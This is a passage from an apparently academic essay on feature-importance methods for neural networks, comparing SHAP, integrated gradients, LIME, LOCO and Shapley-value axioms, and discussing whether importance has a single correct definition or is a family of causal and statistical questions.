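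They then trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. In 20 test cases per data set, they moved individual inputs up and down by as much as 10 per cent of their range and checked whether the scores predicted which direction gave the higher output. They ran a similar test of whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

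The theorem leaves several ways to answer the user's question. Gradients reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes in the input. If the network is linear, SHAP and integrated gradients recover its behaviour exactly. The user can also run the network repeatedly on altered inputs. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, ten pixels may form a watermark, and the output cannot change faster than the pixels do. About 20,000 runs are then enough to detect a watermark effect of more than 1 per cent with over 90 per cent probability and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together.

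This result gives the sceptic little support, because the theorem assumes a definite fact about how the network responds and shows that certain scores do not reveal it. It does not rule out scores with these properties, although Caraker and colleagues misreport it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

### When only sets of inputs matter

Changing an input has a definite effect even in networks where inputs act only together, which the sceptic might cite as cases where importance is undefined. A plot of land measuring 20 by 30 metres has an area of 600 square metres, which can't be divided into a part due to length and a part due to width. Yet adding a metre to the short side adds 30 square metres, adding a metre to the long side adds 20, and lengthening either side by one per cent adds 6. The short side therefore ranks first when the contrast is in metres, but the two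 sides tie when it is in percentages.

Suppose a system fails only when both of its components fail, as in Oesterle and colleagues' example, and that component 1 fails 10 per cent of the time and component 2 fails 80 per cent of the time, independently. When the system has failed, repairing either component would have prevented the failure, so changing one component at a time ranks them equally. But Oesterle and colleagues' explanation score is 0.9 for component 1 and 0.1 for component 2. The components play the same role in the system, so the scores differ only because component 1 fails less often. The researchers regard this as an advantage because a rare fault is a more interesting explanation than a common one. The ranking doesn't help an engineer who wants to know which repair would have worked, because either would have.

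In both examples, individual inputs can be ranked once someone chooses a contrast or decides that rarity should count, but the function doesn't determine that choice. If the distribution is also symmetrical, as when the inputs are two fair coin flips and the output is 1 if they differ, the natural answer is a tie, and a method that must pick one input can only pick arbitrarily.

Importance rankings also depend on what counts as one input. If f = X1 + X2 + 1.5·X3, where X1 = X2 and each input has variance 1, removing X1 or X2 alone and refitting leaves the explained variance unchanged. Removing X3 lowers it by 2.25, and removing X1 and X2 together lowers it by 4. LOCO therefore ranks X3 first among single inputs, but ranks X1 and X2 above X3 if the analyst treats the pair as one input. Rankings can also depend on whether an image is divided into pixels or patches, or a text into words or phrases.

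### A family of questions, causal claims or one score

Raskutti and colleagues accept that feature importance has no universally correct definition and describe it as "a family of questions". Their comparison with fairness makes this view more plausible. A lender who wants ethnicity to be irrelevant could require that decisions be independent of ethnicity (demographic parity), independent of it among people with the same true outcome (equalised odds), or unchanged if an applicant's ethnicity had been different (counterfactual fairness). These correspond to marginal, conditional and causal irrelevance. A model may meet one requirement and violate another, and researchers treat this as a conflict between aims rather than as evidence that fairness has no meaning.

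They find the same problem in models that predict how cells respond when an experimenter suppresses a gene. Suppressing any gene disturbs the cell, so a model can appear successful by learning only the response that all disturbed cells share. Its predictions then depend on whether the experimenter suppressed a gene, but not on which one. Researchers who disagree about how to test such models may therefore be asking about different things.

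A danger of this view is that an analyst could defend any ranking by finding a question it answers. Stating the question before calculating the scores largely prevents this. A method can also fail to answer the question it is meant to answer, as LOCO did when its fitted models could not learn the relevant combinations.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state claims about the inside of language models in causal terms. In their paper, "feature" means a direction or larger subspace of a model's internal activity, not an input. They use Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question, illustrated by a model that refuses harmful requests:

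- Association: does some internal activity predict refusal?
- Intervention: does changing that activity change how often the model refuses?
- Counterfactual: for one prompt that the model answered, would a different activity have made it refuse?

Evidence of an association does not establish an effect. For example, an earlier layer may influence both the activity and the refusal. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the estimand, the interventions they have in mind, and the set of explanations that their evidence cannot distinguish. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, ordinary data cannot distinguish the networks X1 + X2 + 1.5·X3 and 2·X1 + 1.5·X3, but editing X1 alone can.

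They consider counterfactual claims about a model's internal activity largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Claims about inputs are easier to verify, because an analyst can edit one entry and run the network again. Their standard would prevent a bank from presenting a good predictor as a cause, but it would not select one top input. Necessity and sufficiency are both causal measures, yet in the earlier spam filter the link ranked first on necessity and the blocked address ranked first on sufficiency. They do not reject questions about association, since they hold that the right kind of question depends on the researcher's goal.

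The case for a single score rests on axioms. Its best-known advocates include Covert, Lundberg and Lee, who apply Shapley values to predictive power. Reyero Lobo and colleagues set out four axioms. The scores must add up to the total value of all the inputs. Inputs that add equally to every set must receive equal scores. An input that adds nothing to any set must receive zero. When two value functions are added together, each input's scores must add too. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four, so an advocate can say that any rival score breaks at least one reasonable rule for sharing credit, and that a rival's disagreement with the Shapley value is no evidence that importance lacks a correct measure.

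This is a strong argument if the task is to divide an agreed total. But the axioms apply only after the analyst has chosen the value v(S) of each set of inputs, and people who disagree about how to sample the unknown inputs are disagreeing about that choice.

Different axioms also lead to different scores. Verdinelli and Wasserman require that correlation between inputs not affect the score, and that the score in a linear model be the squared weight. In f = X1 + X2 + 1.3·X3, with the usual correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2, the Shapley shares of the explained variance are 1.9, 1.9 and 1.69, so X1 and X2 tie for first place. Under Verdinelli and Wasserman's axioms, the scores are 1, 1 and 1.69, so X3 comes first.

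Reyero Lobo and colleagues regard importance as inherently subjective and propose only a minimal axiom, that a score should be zero exactly when the input adds no information to the others. Shapley values violate it. In the earlier Z·W example, they gave the proxy Q a positive share even though Q added no information to the other inputs. An advocate of Shapley values can reply that Q deserves some credit because it would help anyone who lacked Z. Whether a substitute should get credit depends on what the analyst wants the score for.
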